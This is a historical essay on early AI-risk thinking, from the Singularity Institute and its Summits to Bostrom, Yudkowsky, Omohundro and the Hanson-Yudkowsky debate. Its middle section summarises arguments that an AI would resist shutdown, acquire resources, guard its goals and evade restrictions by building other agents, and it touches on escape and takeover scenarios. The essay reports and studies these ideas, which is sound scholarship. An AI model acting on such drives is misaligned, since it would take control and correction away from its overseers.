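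Kurzweil gave the keynote in 2006, and eleven other people spoke. Four of them, Bostrom, Drexler, Max More and Yudkowsky, had been prominent Extropians. Christine Peterson had founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, and John Smart studied accelerating technological change. The other five were less connected to futurism: the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, the investor Steve Jurvetson, the novelist Cory Doctorow, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben.

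Few of the twelve shared the Institute's worry that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity because of a mistake in its goals, and probably only Yudkowsky and Bostrom were known for arguing this. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines and mostly looked forward to it. Hofstadter was sceptical of such forecasts. McKibben, who had written a book urging people to refuse genetic enhancement and similar technologies, worried that they would work as their supporters hoped. Drexler was known for his warnings about nanotechnology.

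Later Summits kept this mixture, with speakers such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Intel's Justin Rattner and the mathematician Stephen Wolfram. The broad programme let the Institute put Yudkowsky on a stage with famous people, and some of his worry reached the newspapers. Wikipedia cites an article, published four days after the 2007 Summit opened, with the headline "Scientists Fear Day Computers Become Smarter Than Humans". But someone who came to hear Kurzweil could easily go home more enthusiastic about AI.

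### DeepMind and the 2010 Summit

The Summits are now often remembered because, according to the usual story, DeepMind's founders met Thiel, their first major investor, through the 2010 Summit. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the London company that year to build AGI, and Google bought it in January 2014.

Hassabis gave a talk at the 2010 Summit, "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI", which is listed on a page for DeepMind's own podcast (DeepMind, 2019). Accounts differ on where he met Thiel. According to LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, they met at the conference. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places the meeting at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house. In that account, Yudkowsky introduced them, and Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, was delighted to see a chessboard in the living room. He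 had been preparing for the meeting for a year and meant to use chess as his "unique hook".

Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind for which he interviewed Hassabis, links the two versions. According to *Book Review*, a blogger's summary of the book, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Legg already knew Yudkowsky's circle and had helped to popularise the term AGI. The dates fit, because the Summit took place in San Francisco in mid-August and Metz and colleagues report that the founders were at work by the autumn. So the usual story is right about the introduction, but the pitch probably took place at Thiel's house. Hassabis had been looking for a way to reach Thiel long before the conference.

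Mallaby told the podcaster Ferriss (2026) that Thiel was interested but kept his distance, and that Luke Nosek, another partner in Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund, was more enthusiastic. The other partners thought London an absurd place for such a company, but Nosek promised to fly there for board meetings and got the deal through. In Mallaby's account, the firm paid $2 million for half the company. Metz and colleagues give £1.4 million, or roughly $2.25 million, which is close enough to be the same investment. *DeepMind and Google* reports that Thiel put up £1.4 million of the £2 million raised.

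The Institute had long wanted to win other AI projects over to Friendly AI, and in 2010 its conference helped one of the most ambitious, DeepMind, get started. DeepMind's founders took the danger seriously. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that the goal was "to mitigate the downsides" of AI without stopping its development, and when the founders sold the company to Google they insisted on an independent board to oversee any AGI. But the Institute had no control over what DeepMind built, and *Book Review* judges the oversight plan a complete failure, since no such board exists today. A critic could reasonably say that the Institute sped up the development of the technology it feared. A defender could reply that somebody would have funded Hassabis anyway, and that it was better for him to have met Yudkowsky first. Hassabis's year of preparation supports the claim that he would have found funding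 elsewhere, but very few investors in 2010 would have paid for an AGI company with no product.

### Ben Goertzel and OpenCog

The Institute was also still backing attempts to build AGI. In May 2007 it replaced its original statement of purpose with "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and in September Goertzel became its director of research. He was an odd choice for an organisation mainly interested in caution, because he ran a company, Novamente, that was trying to build AGI. He had also helped to organise a 2006 workshop that led to an annual AGI conference from 2008.

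In July 2008 the Institute and Novamente helped found OpenCog, an open-source AGI project directed by Goertzel. Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software, funded eleven interns that summer. OpenCog stores knowledge in a single large network of concepts and relations, with numbers showing how well supported each one is. Several methods work on this network: one draws logical inferences, another evolves small programs, and a third selects which parts to process. Goertzel bet that each method would get stuck on its own, but that the others could supply what it was missing. For example, a program learned by trial and error might suggest a pattern that the inference method could apply to other cases.

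Anyone could copy OpenCog's code, which was in tension with Yudkowsky's warning about AI built without real understanding. Goertzel could answer that the code was far from dangerous, and that people learn how to make a machine safe partly by building early versions of it. OpenCog did nothing in those years that came close to testing either view.

The Institute's "support" for OpenCog could have meant anything from a salary to the use of its name, so the project alone is weak evidence of what the Institute wanted. Goertzel's job title and the 2007 statement of purpose are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. OpenCog stayed at the centre of his work for the Institute until 2010, when he published a criticism of its views on AI risk. The Institute also rewrote its purpose that year. Its new aims were to develop the "theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, support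 a community of researchers, and otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology. The new version stated the goal of building the AI less plainly than the 2007 one had.

### Other groups that warned of catastrophe

Three older or neighbouring organisations also told the public that new technology could end in disaster:

- The Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Peterson founded in 1986, was concerned with nanotechnology. Drexler had warned that machines able to copy themselves could spread out of control and destroy living things. Foresight's remedy was for responsible people to develop the technology first, and it drew up safety guidelines for them.
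- The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded in 1998, was a membership organisation for transhumanists of all kinds. It acknowledged grave risks, but its main business was defending people's right to enhance themselves. It later took the name Humanity+.
- The Lifeboat Foundation, which Eric Klien started after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had the broadest list of dangers. It proposed a separate "shield" against each, including engineered diseases, nanotechnology and AI, and hoped to settle people in space in case the shields failed.

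Unlike all three, the Singularity Institute treated AI as the problem on which the others depended. A Friendly AI, if it came first, could deal with nanotechnology and disease, but shields and space colonies would not help if an unfriendly one came first. This gave the Institute a clear programme, but one that depended on Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. If that argument turned out to be wrong, the Lifeboat Foundation's long list would still contain real dangers.

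The groups looked much alike to outsiders, and they shared people and donors. Peterson and Bostrom both sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board. In late 2010 Thiel invited wealthy people in Silicon Valley to hear from eight organisations he favoured. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* lists Foresight, Humanity+ and the Singularity Institute among them, along with a group that wanted to build cities at sea. Thiel offered to match each guest's gifts up to $1,000 per organisation, so with about 200 guests, each organisation could receive at most $200,000 from him.

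### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom took the same concerns to Oxford, where in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute with money from a new interdisciplinary school that the computing author James Martin had endowed there. The institute belonged to the philosophy faculty and studied existential risks, human enhancement and how to reason about a very uncertain future. *Communities*, an issue of the magazine Asterisk with an article on the institute's history, credits it with the concept of existential risk. This slightly overstates the institute's role, since Bostrom had published the concept in 2002.

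The Oxford centre was small, and several of its staff came from the transhumanist mailing lists. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who soon joined it, had been an active Extropian. The centre's advantage was the Oxford name, because a journalist or civil servant who would have ignored a charity with "Singularity" in its name might still take a call from an Oxford philosopher. Academic publishers were also open to Bostrom. He and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. Yudkowsky, who had no degree, wrote chapters for it alongside established scientists.

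The Singularity Institute could do things that a university would have found difficult, such as employing a self-taught researcher for years on a problem that had no journal, letting him write for a blog, holding a conference with novelists and investors, and backing an AGI project. It was free to try things that might look foolish, and the university centre complemented it by supplying academic standing. The centre also sponsored Yudkowsky's new outlet, Overcoming Bias.

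The Institute had no academic referees, so few outsiders were obliged to read its work closely and say what was wrong with it. The centre had to follow the university's rules on hiring and fundraising. Its relations with the philosophy faculty eventually broke down over such matters, and Oxford closed it in 2024.

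## 2001 to 2012: the arguments about existential risk and machine ethics

Between 2001 and 2008 Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few others worked out the argument that supporters of the Singularity Institute gave for its work. They published it in pieces, for different readers, so it is easier to follow as a list:

1. People will probably build machines more intelligent than themselves. The mathematician Alan Turing expected this in the early 1950s and thought such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".
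2. Such a machine could improve its own design, perhaps very fast. Good wrote of an "explosion" of this kind in 1959, six years before his better-known paper, and a short story by John W. Campbell had featured a self-improving machine in 1935.
3. People could not then stop or correct it. Turing thought machines would take control at some stage, and Vinge explained in 1993 why locking one up would fail.
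4. Intelligence alone would not make it good. Yudkowsky came to this view between 2001 and 2003.
5. Almost any goal would give it reasons to protect itself and to gather resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in 2007.
6. Human values are too complex for a short list, so a builder who wrote one would probably leave out something vital. Minsky warned in 1984 that people cannot state their own goals clearly enough for a powerful machine, and Yudkowsky made the point about the sheer number of human values in 2004.
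7. Extinction would cost the lives of everyone who might have lived later, so lowering the risk of it matters more than almost anything else. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar argument in 1984, and Bostrom put numbers on it in 2003.
8. Work done before the machine exists can lower the risk. The Institute assumed this from 2001, without much evidence either way.

Many of these ideas were old. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran the Institute, compiled a timeline, ending in 1993, of early arguments about AI as a possible catastrophe.

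Someone who gives each of the eight claims an 80% chance and treats them as independent should give the whole argument only about a 17% chance. The claims aren't independent, because anyone who believes in a fast intelligence explosion will also find it easier to believe that people could not stop the result. An AI that improved slowly could also be dangerous. The 17% figure is still useful because it shows how much depends on the claim about future people. If extinction is bad enough, a 17% chance of it is more than enough reason to act.

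### Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first

Bostrom presented his ideas on extinction at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. In a message that appears in the institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he offered the group an expanded version and wondered whether it might become one of its white papers. It was published in a transhumanist journal instead. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined existential risks to include both extinction and anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth.

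The second half of that definition covers a lot. Bostrom sorted the disasters into four kinds:

- "Bangs" are sudden extinctions.
- "Crunches" leave people alive but stop them for good from becoming "posthuman".
- "Shrieks" produce a posthuman world that is only a narrow part of what would have been desirable.
- "Whimpers" are posthuman civilisations that gradually lose everything we value.

Under Bostrom's definition, a peaceful world that stayed at today's level of technology forever would count as an existential disaster. A transhumanist would probably agree, but many other people would not, and they can accept his worry about extinction without accepting the rest of the definition.

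Bostrom gave AI less prominence than Yudkowsky did. In his rough ranking of eleven bangs, "badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. His example, which Yudkowsky had also discussed, was a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem. Like Yudkowsky, he wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help with the dangers of nanotechnology but not the other way round. This was an example of what he called "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

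Yudkowsky and Bostrom differed on the use of force. Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* had told readers to leave other people's technologies alone. Bostrom argued that if a country insisted on developing self-copying nanotechnology without safeguards, and all persuasion failed, others might have to attack it first.

He thought that setting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided". He called this a subjective opinion and didn't derive it from anything. The estimate has no time limit, so it can't be compared directly with later estimates for a single century. He added that even a 1% probability would deserve serious attention because of what was at stake, and the following year he tried to calculate the stakes.

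In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it contains 10^13 stars and that an advanced civilisation could get 10^42 computer operations a second from each. He estimated that a human brain needs at most 10^17 operations a second, so the supercluster could run 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 a second. For readers who do not count minds in computers, he assumed ten billion ordinary people around each star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second.

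Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than haste. If the supercluster stays usable for a billion years, a low figure given how long galaxies last, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the possible value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains a hundredth of that value, as much as a delay of ten million years would lose. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than one in a hundred million.

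The comparison between safety and speed doesn't depend on whether the supercluster could hold 10^38 people or 10^23, because the gains from each are fractions of the same total. The size of that total matters only when someone compares reducing existential risk with, say, curing malaria. Bostrom's rule of thumb, which he called Maxipok, was to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He acknowledged that there are other moral aims.

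He also considered the view that we have no duty to bring future people into existence. On that view, the loss from extinction in 2003 would have been about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a vast disaster, which Bostrom put on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease. But he added that if there was even a 1% chance that some people then alive could survive for billions of years with new technology, those people had an enormous amount to lose from extinction, and also from delay, since they might die of old age first. Anyone who cares only about existing people therefore has to trade safety against speed. Many Extropians hoped to live to see the Singularity, so this part of the paper probably described their position better than the part about 10^29 lives.

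The argument was hard to act on because nobody in 2003 could say with confidence whether a given project would raise or lower the risk. The Institute itself was still planning to build an AI. Bostrom's arithmetic makes this problem worse, because it gives a tiny increase in risk the same overriding importance as a tiny reduction. The argument also raises the question of whether someone should act on a very small probability of an enormous benefit, which the groups later discussed as "Pascal's mugging".

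Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, restated the case and claimed that many theories of value support it, not just utilitarianism. By then the meaning of his older phrase "astronomical waste" had changed. According to the online reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who cite it in favour of caring about the far future usually mean the loss if humanity never expanded into space, rather than the loss from delay.

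### Coherent extrapolated volition

If a powerful AI would keep whatever goals its builders gave it, the builders had to choose well. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed what a Friendly AI should aim at. He thought the hardest problem was finding any goal that a programmer could write into a machine without accidentally wiping out humanity. He considered choosing something "nice" for the AI to do only moderately difficult, though a mistake there would be just as fatal.

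His explanation starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, because he wrongly thinks the diamond is in it. Someone who hands over box A has done what Fred said but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky called what Fred would choose if he knew the facts his "volition". He then extended the idea to everyone on Earth:

1. The AI models each person in as much detail as it needs.
2. It predicts what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further in each other's company. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but wishes he were free of hatred, the murder is not part of his volition.
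3. It estimates how far to trust each prediction. A wish counts for less if the AI can't predict it reliably, if it conflicts with the same person's other wishes, or if the person would find it hard to understand today.
4. It looks for agreement. This is not a majority vote, since a strong and clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%. It takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.
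5. It uses what it finds mainly to answer one question: what program would humanity want to run next? The answer might be a different AI, a constitution or nothing at all.

Yudkowsky called the procedure an "initial dynamic" because of this last step. The procedure was supposed to hand the decision back to humanity and then, if people wished, disappear. If human wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut down safely and let the programmers see that the plan had failed.

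Yudkowsky worried that programmers might be wrong about morality without knowing it. He pointed out that most Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, including some changes we now consider obvious progress. An AI built with the morals of 1800 would have prevented those changes. He complained that other people who wrote about AI morality each had four great principles or ten commandments to program in, and that none had asked what would happen if the principles were mistaken. He said he made his own early mistake about superintelligence and morality at sixteen and did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty, in 1999 or 2000. His published writing suggests he admitted it a little later.

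Yudkowsky also wanted to give people no reason to fight over the first AI. He asked himself what he would tell terrorists who were writing one and were honestly afraid of making a mistake, and then tried to follow his own advice. The terrorists would reject any advice to program in American values, as Americans would reject theirs. But both might accept the advice not to trust their present selves and to consult what everyone would want on reflection, since each side would expect to be proved right.

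His reservations take up much of the document. He wrote that it would not become badly out of date for about a month, then added that it had done so in two days, because he had confused the procedure for choosing a future with a description of a pleasant future to live in. He said he might abandon the whole idea in 2005. He worried that perhaps only 20% of people care about kindness even on reflection, and that the other 80% might then vote to allow cruelty or to exclude the 20% altogether. He would not add a bill of rights to prevent this, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality. At most, he would allow a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no, and perhaps three attempts in total. He was also unsure whether an AI could predict people accurately without creating conscious copies of them.

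These worries are serious, and one of them is more serious than Yudkowsky admitted. The procedure still requires some choices that people disagree about, such as whose wishes count at the start. He proposed starting with all living humans, who could then decide whether to include chimpanzees. He accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different final results. So the programmers would still have a great deal of influence, though less than if they wrote the commandments themselves. The document also "says what I currently want", in his words, but gives no method for building it.

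Eliezer Yudkowsky feared that people would enjoy discussing his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, too much. On the SL4 mailing list, he banned speculation about what the procedure would decide, except by donors to the Singularity Institute. A $10 donation bought 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 bought the right to argue until the Singularity.

### Why an AI would not be safe by default

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, put his case to a more general audience, in the Oxford volume on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. He had finished a draft by August 2006, before he began blogging (Yudkowsky, 2006). It opens with the claim that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". He meant scholars and AI researchers as much as the public. He remarked that making stars out of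 hydrogen is also hard, but that astronomers, unlike AI researchers, don't have a reputation for promising results and failing to deliver them.

The chapter repeats the warning in *Creating Friendly AI* against imagining an AI as a kind of person. People have this habit because they share almost all of their mental machinery, so they can usually predict one another by asking what they would do themselves. This works badly for a mind with a different design. An AI could kill people without hating them, because they are made of atoms that it could use for something else. A well-meaning programmer might also fail to notice a mistake in time. As an example, Yudkowsky retold a story, which may not be true, about researchers who trained a program to spot tanks in photographs. It did very well, but somebody then realised that it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the tank pictures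 were all taken under cloud and the others in sunshine.

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to explain the risk of sudden change in AI. A chain reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly fewer than one further split, and grows without limit if it causes slightly more than one. He applied this to an AI whose improvements lead to further improvements. If each leads to 0.9994 more on average, a single improvement produces about 1,700 in total before the process stops, but if each leads to 1.0006, the process never stops. Researchers might see almost no difference between the two systems the day before the sudden change. The analogy shows that a gradual change can have a sudden effect. It is not evidence that AI has such a threshold, because improvements to a program may well get harder to find, whereas uranium atoms do not get harder to split as the reaction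 goes on.

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) gave a more systematic reason to expect trouble. He listed four "natural drives" of such systems: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He started from John von Neumann's work in economics, which shows that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising a single quantity, its "utility". An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. If it would pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, it can end up back with A and less money. A system able to redesign itself would find and remove such waste, so Omohundro expected many kinds of self-improving systems to end up behaving like the agents in economics textbooks.

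In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for the first AGI conference, Omohundro (2008) described a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It would have reason to resist being switched off, because it could then no longer play; to acquire more computers, because they would improve its game; and to protect its goal, because with a different one it would play less chess in future. None of this requires malice or an instinct for survival. In his conference talk, which appears in Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he considered making a machine feel sick when it changed itself. He thought it would treat the nausea as a problem to solve, perhaps by building other agents to do the forbidden computations, and he called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature".

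Omohundro defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which allows for a designer to counteract it. His argument also applies best to a system that plans far ahead in pursuit of one fixed goal in the real world. A chess program that only calculates moves on the board would not try to acquire more computers, because nothing in its calculations represents computers. Omohundro showed that a system of the first kind would be dangerous without special care, but the Institute still had to argue that people would build one.

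The special care needed depended on how complicated human values are. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky supposed for the sake of argument that human psychology was the sum of 245 separate drives. If programmers copied ten of them perfectly into an AI, it would give no weight to the other 235 and would sacrifice any of them for the smallest gain in the ten. An AI that cared about human safety but not freedom might lock everybody up to keep them safe. He expected most actual failures to be much cruder, like the smiley faces in his dispute with Hibbard.

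In his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that leaving out even one value could ruin the rest. In his example, a mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

It is hard to dispute that people have many values. It is less clear that this makes an AI difficult to instruct, because that follows only if somebody has to write the values down. Modern language models learn from large amounts of human writing and can describe what people would object to in most plans, including plans their programmers never thought about. This makes part of the problem easier than Yudkowsky's picture of the commandments suggests. But, as in the dispute with Hibbard, the fact that a model can describe human values well doesn't show that it will act on them.

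### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008, Hanson, an economist who had previously worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA, argued with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias about whether one AI project would get far ahead of the others. If one did, the goals of its AI would decide the outcome. If many projects advanced together, their AIs might keep each other in check, much as companies and countries do, even if some had dangerous goals. The Institute later published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI suddenly improving itself beyond everyone else.

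Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for improving its own tools. It keeps the best ones secret and plans to keep improving them until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. His real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand professionals. Engelbart was well placed to take over the world by this method, if anyone was, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up.

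Hanson reasoned that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also thought the best competitor's lead over the rest grows when early wins bring in more resources and when quality depends on a few crucial choices, but shrinks when competitors share standards, depend on one another for supplies or can copy each other's ideas. He believed that information had leaked more and more easily over human history, and that this explained why the first farmers and industrialists hadn't displaced everyone else as completely as the first form of life on Earth had.

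He expected change to be fast. Farming and then industry had sped up economic growth, and he estimated from this pattern that another such transition could make the world economy double in weeks or months. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, and he thought uploaded human minds would probably be the cause.

Yudkowsky's best argument was that Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents but did not improve what mattered most, the brains of the people designing the next tools. An AI that improved its own thinking would be improving the designer. He said he focused mostly on this feedback, and that it explained "human brains taking over but Doug Engelbart failing to do so". On an evolutionary scale, the human brain is a fairly small modification of the ape brain, yet people, unlike chimpanzees, went to the Moon. If evolution could produce such a change blindly,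 a mind that searched for such changes deliberately might find several in a row. He thought farming and industry were the wrong comparison because human intelligence stayed the same throughout.

Hanson objected that concepts like this one had never been tested. He argued that economists' ideas about growth and competition had a record of successes and failures, whereas Yudkowsky was using new abstractions to predict an event without precedent. Yudkowsky replied that a record from a world where human brains were fixed was of little use for predicting a world where they no longer were. Neither changed the other's mind much. They held a live debate in 2011, and the book ends with a technical report by Yudkowsky on the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement it makes.

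The central question is how a system's rate of improvement depends on its ability. Suppose the rate is proportional to ability raised to some power k. If k is below one, the system's percentage growth rate falls over time. If k equals one, ability grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If k is above one, the formula reaches infinity in a finite time, as in the calculation Yudkowsky had sent to the Extropians in 1996. Nobody in 2008 knew the value of k, or whether one value would hold for long. Even a high value would not settle the matter, because competitors who can copy each other's improvements could all speed up together.

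The evidence up to 2026 favours Hanson on the number of projects. Several companies, in more than one country, have built systems of similar ability, and none has kept a large lead for long. They use published ideas, hire each other's staff and rely on enormous numbers of computers and many small improvements. Nothing so far resembles a small team working out the theory of intelligence and using it to take over.

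Yudkowsky's predictions about what AI would be like were more accurate than Hanson's. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense knowledge by hand, and expected progress to depend on accumulating such content. The most capable systems instead learn nearly all their knowledge using fairly simple and general methods. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and after three days beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky cited this as support for his side, though a board game is much narrower than the whole economy. Hanson also expected uploads, which have not arrived.

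Their central disagreement was about what happens once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI. It remains unresolved, as these systems have only recently started to do a substantial part of that work. The Institute came to state its claim more cautiously. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote that human-level AI "may" lead, "fairly rapidly", to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

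### Academic machine ethics

Meanwhile, some academics were working on ethics for machines that people could already build or soon would. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, helped organise a 2005 symposium that gave the field of machine ethics its name. *History of AI Risk Thought*, an encyclopedia-style article, describes this work and the arguments on the Extropians list as developing at about the same time.

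The Andersons wrote programs that reached ethical decisions. One of them, MedEthEx, addressed whether a nurse or doctor should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The program rated each choice on three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. It inferred a general rule from a few cases on which ethicists agreed: try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do some harm or lose a great deal of benefit. The Andersons later used similar methods in a small robot that reminds people to take their medicine and decides when to tell a doctor that someone has refused.

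*Moral Machines* (2009), by the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen, is a broader survey. They compared "top-down" designs, in which programmers build in an ethical theory, with "bottom-up" designs, in which a machine learns from experience as a child does, and they expected the best systems to combine the two. They were concerned about machines that already acted without supervision, such as trading programs, or soon might, such as military robots. They predicted that within a few years a computer acting without human oversight would cause a catastrophe, by which they meant an accident that kills many people rather than human extinction.

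In 2009 three of the Institute's supporters, Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton, presented *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* at a conference on computing and philosophy in Asia. They pointed out that academics in machine ethics usually assumed that machines would be less able than people, and that engineers would improve them gradually in a society that could correct them. These assumptions were reasonable for robots of the near future, but might all be false for a machine at or above human ability. In a companion paper, *Which Consequentialism?*, they considered the advice to build in a theory that judges actions by their results. They showed that such a theory leaves many questions open, such as whether to maximise total or average happiness and which beings count. A human utilitarian who gets one of these wrong still has ordinary feelings to hold them back, which a machine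 would lack.

In *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Louie Helm went through the standard moral theories. They asked readers to imagine a genie with unlimited power that takes every instruction literally. It might replace humanity with whatever tiny devices feel the most pleasure per gram if told to maximise pleasure, or painlessly kill everyone if told to minimise suffering. They concluded that no existing theory was safe to give a machine that powerful, and proposed research into what people would want after reflection, which philosophers had long discussed under names such as "ideal preferences". The proposal connected Yudkowsky's 2004 idea with an academic literature that he had mostly ignored.

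The two sides gave sensible answers to different questions. The genie is a good way to test a moral theory, but it doesn't describe a hospital robot well. The Andersons' rule for refusals doesn't have to work for a machine with unlimited power, since the worst their robot can do is annoy a patient or call a doctor too late. For the same reason, their success with a few medical cases is little evidence about an AI that could overpower its makers.

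The Institute and the academics borrowed from each other. The Institute's writers adopted academic terms such as "artificial moral agent" and submitted papers to the academics' conferences. Wallach and Allen discussed Friendly AI in their book, although they regarded an intelligence explosion as speculative. The exchange gave the academics a set of extreme cases and gave the Institute some practice in writing for reviewers who did not already agree with it.

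This went no further for several reasons. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues gave the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe "resulting from an intelligence explosion". Anyone who doubted such an explosion would happen had little reason to join in. People at the Institute thought that rules for weak machines would fail on strong ones, so they saw little benefit in helping to write such rules. Academics also needed results within a few years, and a working program for medical dilemmas counted as a result.

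The Institute widened the distance by publishing little. Yudkowsky and a few colleagues spent much of 2005 to 2007 on the mathematics of self-improving AI but released almost none of it, partly because they feared helping others build AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe. In March 2012, the Institute counted more peer-reviewed papers due out that year than it had published in the previous eleven years.

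## 2006 to 2015: the essays and fiction that members read together

While the Singularity Institute was publishing few papers, Yudkowsky was writing hundreds of essays. Most first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of judgement. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, the blog began in November 2006 with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main authors. The essays largely took the place of the book on rationality that Yudkowsky had planned in 2003.

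From August 2007 to May 2009, Yudkowsky posted to the blog almost every day because he suspected that a daily deadline would make him write faster. Yudkowsky (2008) gave the blog's traffic as about 250,000 page views a month. When he opened LessWrong in March 2009, he moved his old posts there so that the new site would not start empty. Readers called them the Sequences because he had arranged them in series. Later essays relied heavily on earlier ones, and he published a graph of the connections to help readers navigate them.

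### What the Sequences teach

The essays are mostly about how to form accurate beliefs. They start from the idea that a person can be more or less sure of something, say 1% or 70%, and that new evidence should change that figure by a definite amount. Bayes's theorem, a standard result in probability, gives the amount.

Yudkowsky had explained the theorem in 2003, before the blog existed, in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes’s Theorem*. He used a problem that researchers had put to doctors. Of women aged forty who go for routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. The test comes out positive for 80% of the women with cancer and for 9.6% of those without it. How likely is a woman with a positive result to have cancer? Most doctors said between 70% and 80%, and only about 15% of them got it right. The easiest way to find the answer is to imagine 10,000 women:

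- 100 have cancer, and 80 of these test positive.
- 9,900 do not have cancer, and about 950 of these test positive.
- In total 1,030 women test positive, and 80 of them have cancer, which is 7.8%.

The doctors had confused the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. When researchers stated the problem in whole numbers of women, 46% of doctors solved it. People well outside Yudkowsky's circle read the essay. In Coding Horror's *An Initiate of the Bayesian Conspiracy*, a programmer called it "extraordinary".

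In the same example, 20 of the 8,970 women who test negative have cancer, so a negative result lowers the chance from 1% to about 0.2%. The chances after a positive and a negative result, weighted by how often each result occurs, average out to the original 1%. Yudkowsky turned this into a rule about arguments: if seeing something would support your theory, not seeing it has to count against the theory, at least a little. His example was Earl Warren, California's attorney general, who in 1942 took the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans as an ominous sign. Warren would surely have taken sabotage as a sign of a plot, so the lack of it could not also be evidence of one.

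In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, Yudkowsky imagined a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets and a box that always beeps for the winning ticket, but also beeps for a quarter of the losing ones. Each independent box that beeps for a ticket multiplies its odds of winning by four. A ticket that passes ten boxes is still unlikely to be the winner. A losing ticket would pass all ten only about once in a million tries, but there are so many tickets that more than a hundred losing ones would pass. It takes fourteen boxes to make a ticket a 2-to-1 favourite, and seventeen to be 99% sure of it. The more possibilities there are at the start, the more evidence you need to pick one out.

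Many of the early posts describe cognitive biases, the systematic mistakes that psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman had found in human judgement. In one experiment, three groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88. Yudkowsky suspected that people think about the deaths of billions in much the same way. A slogan from the essays, "shut up and multiply", meant that readers should trust the arithmetic over their feelings.

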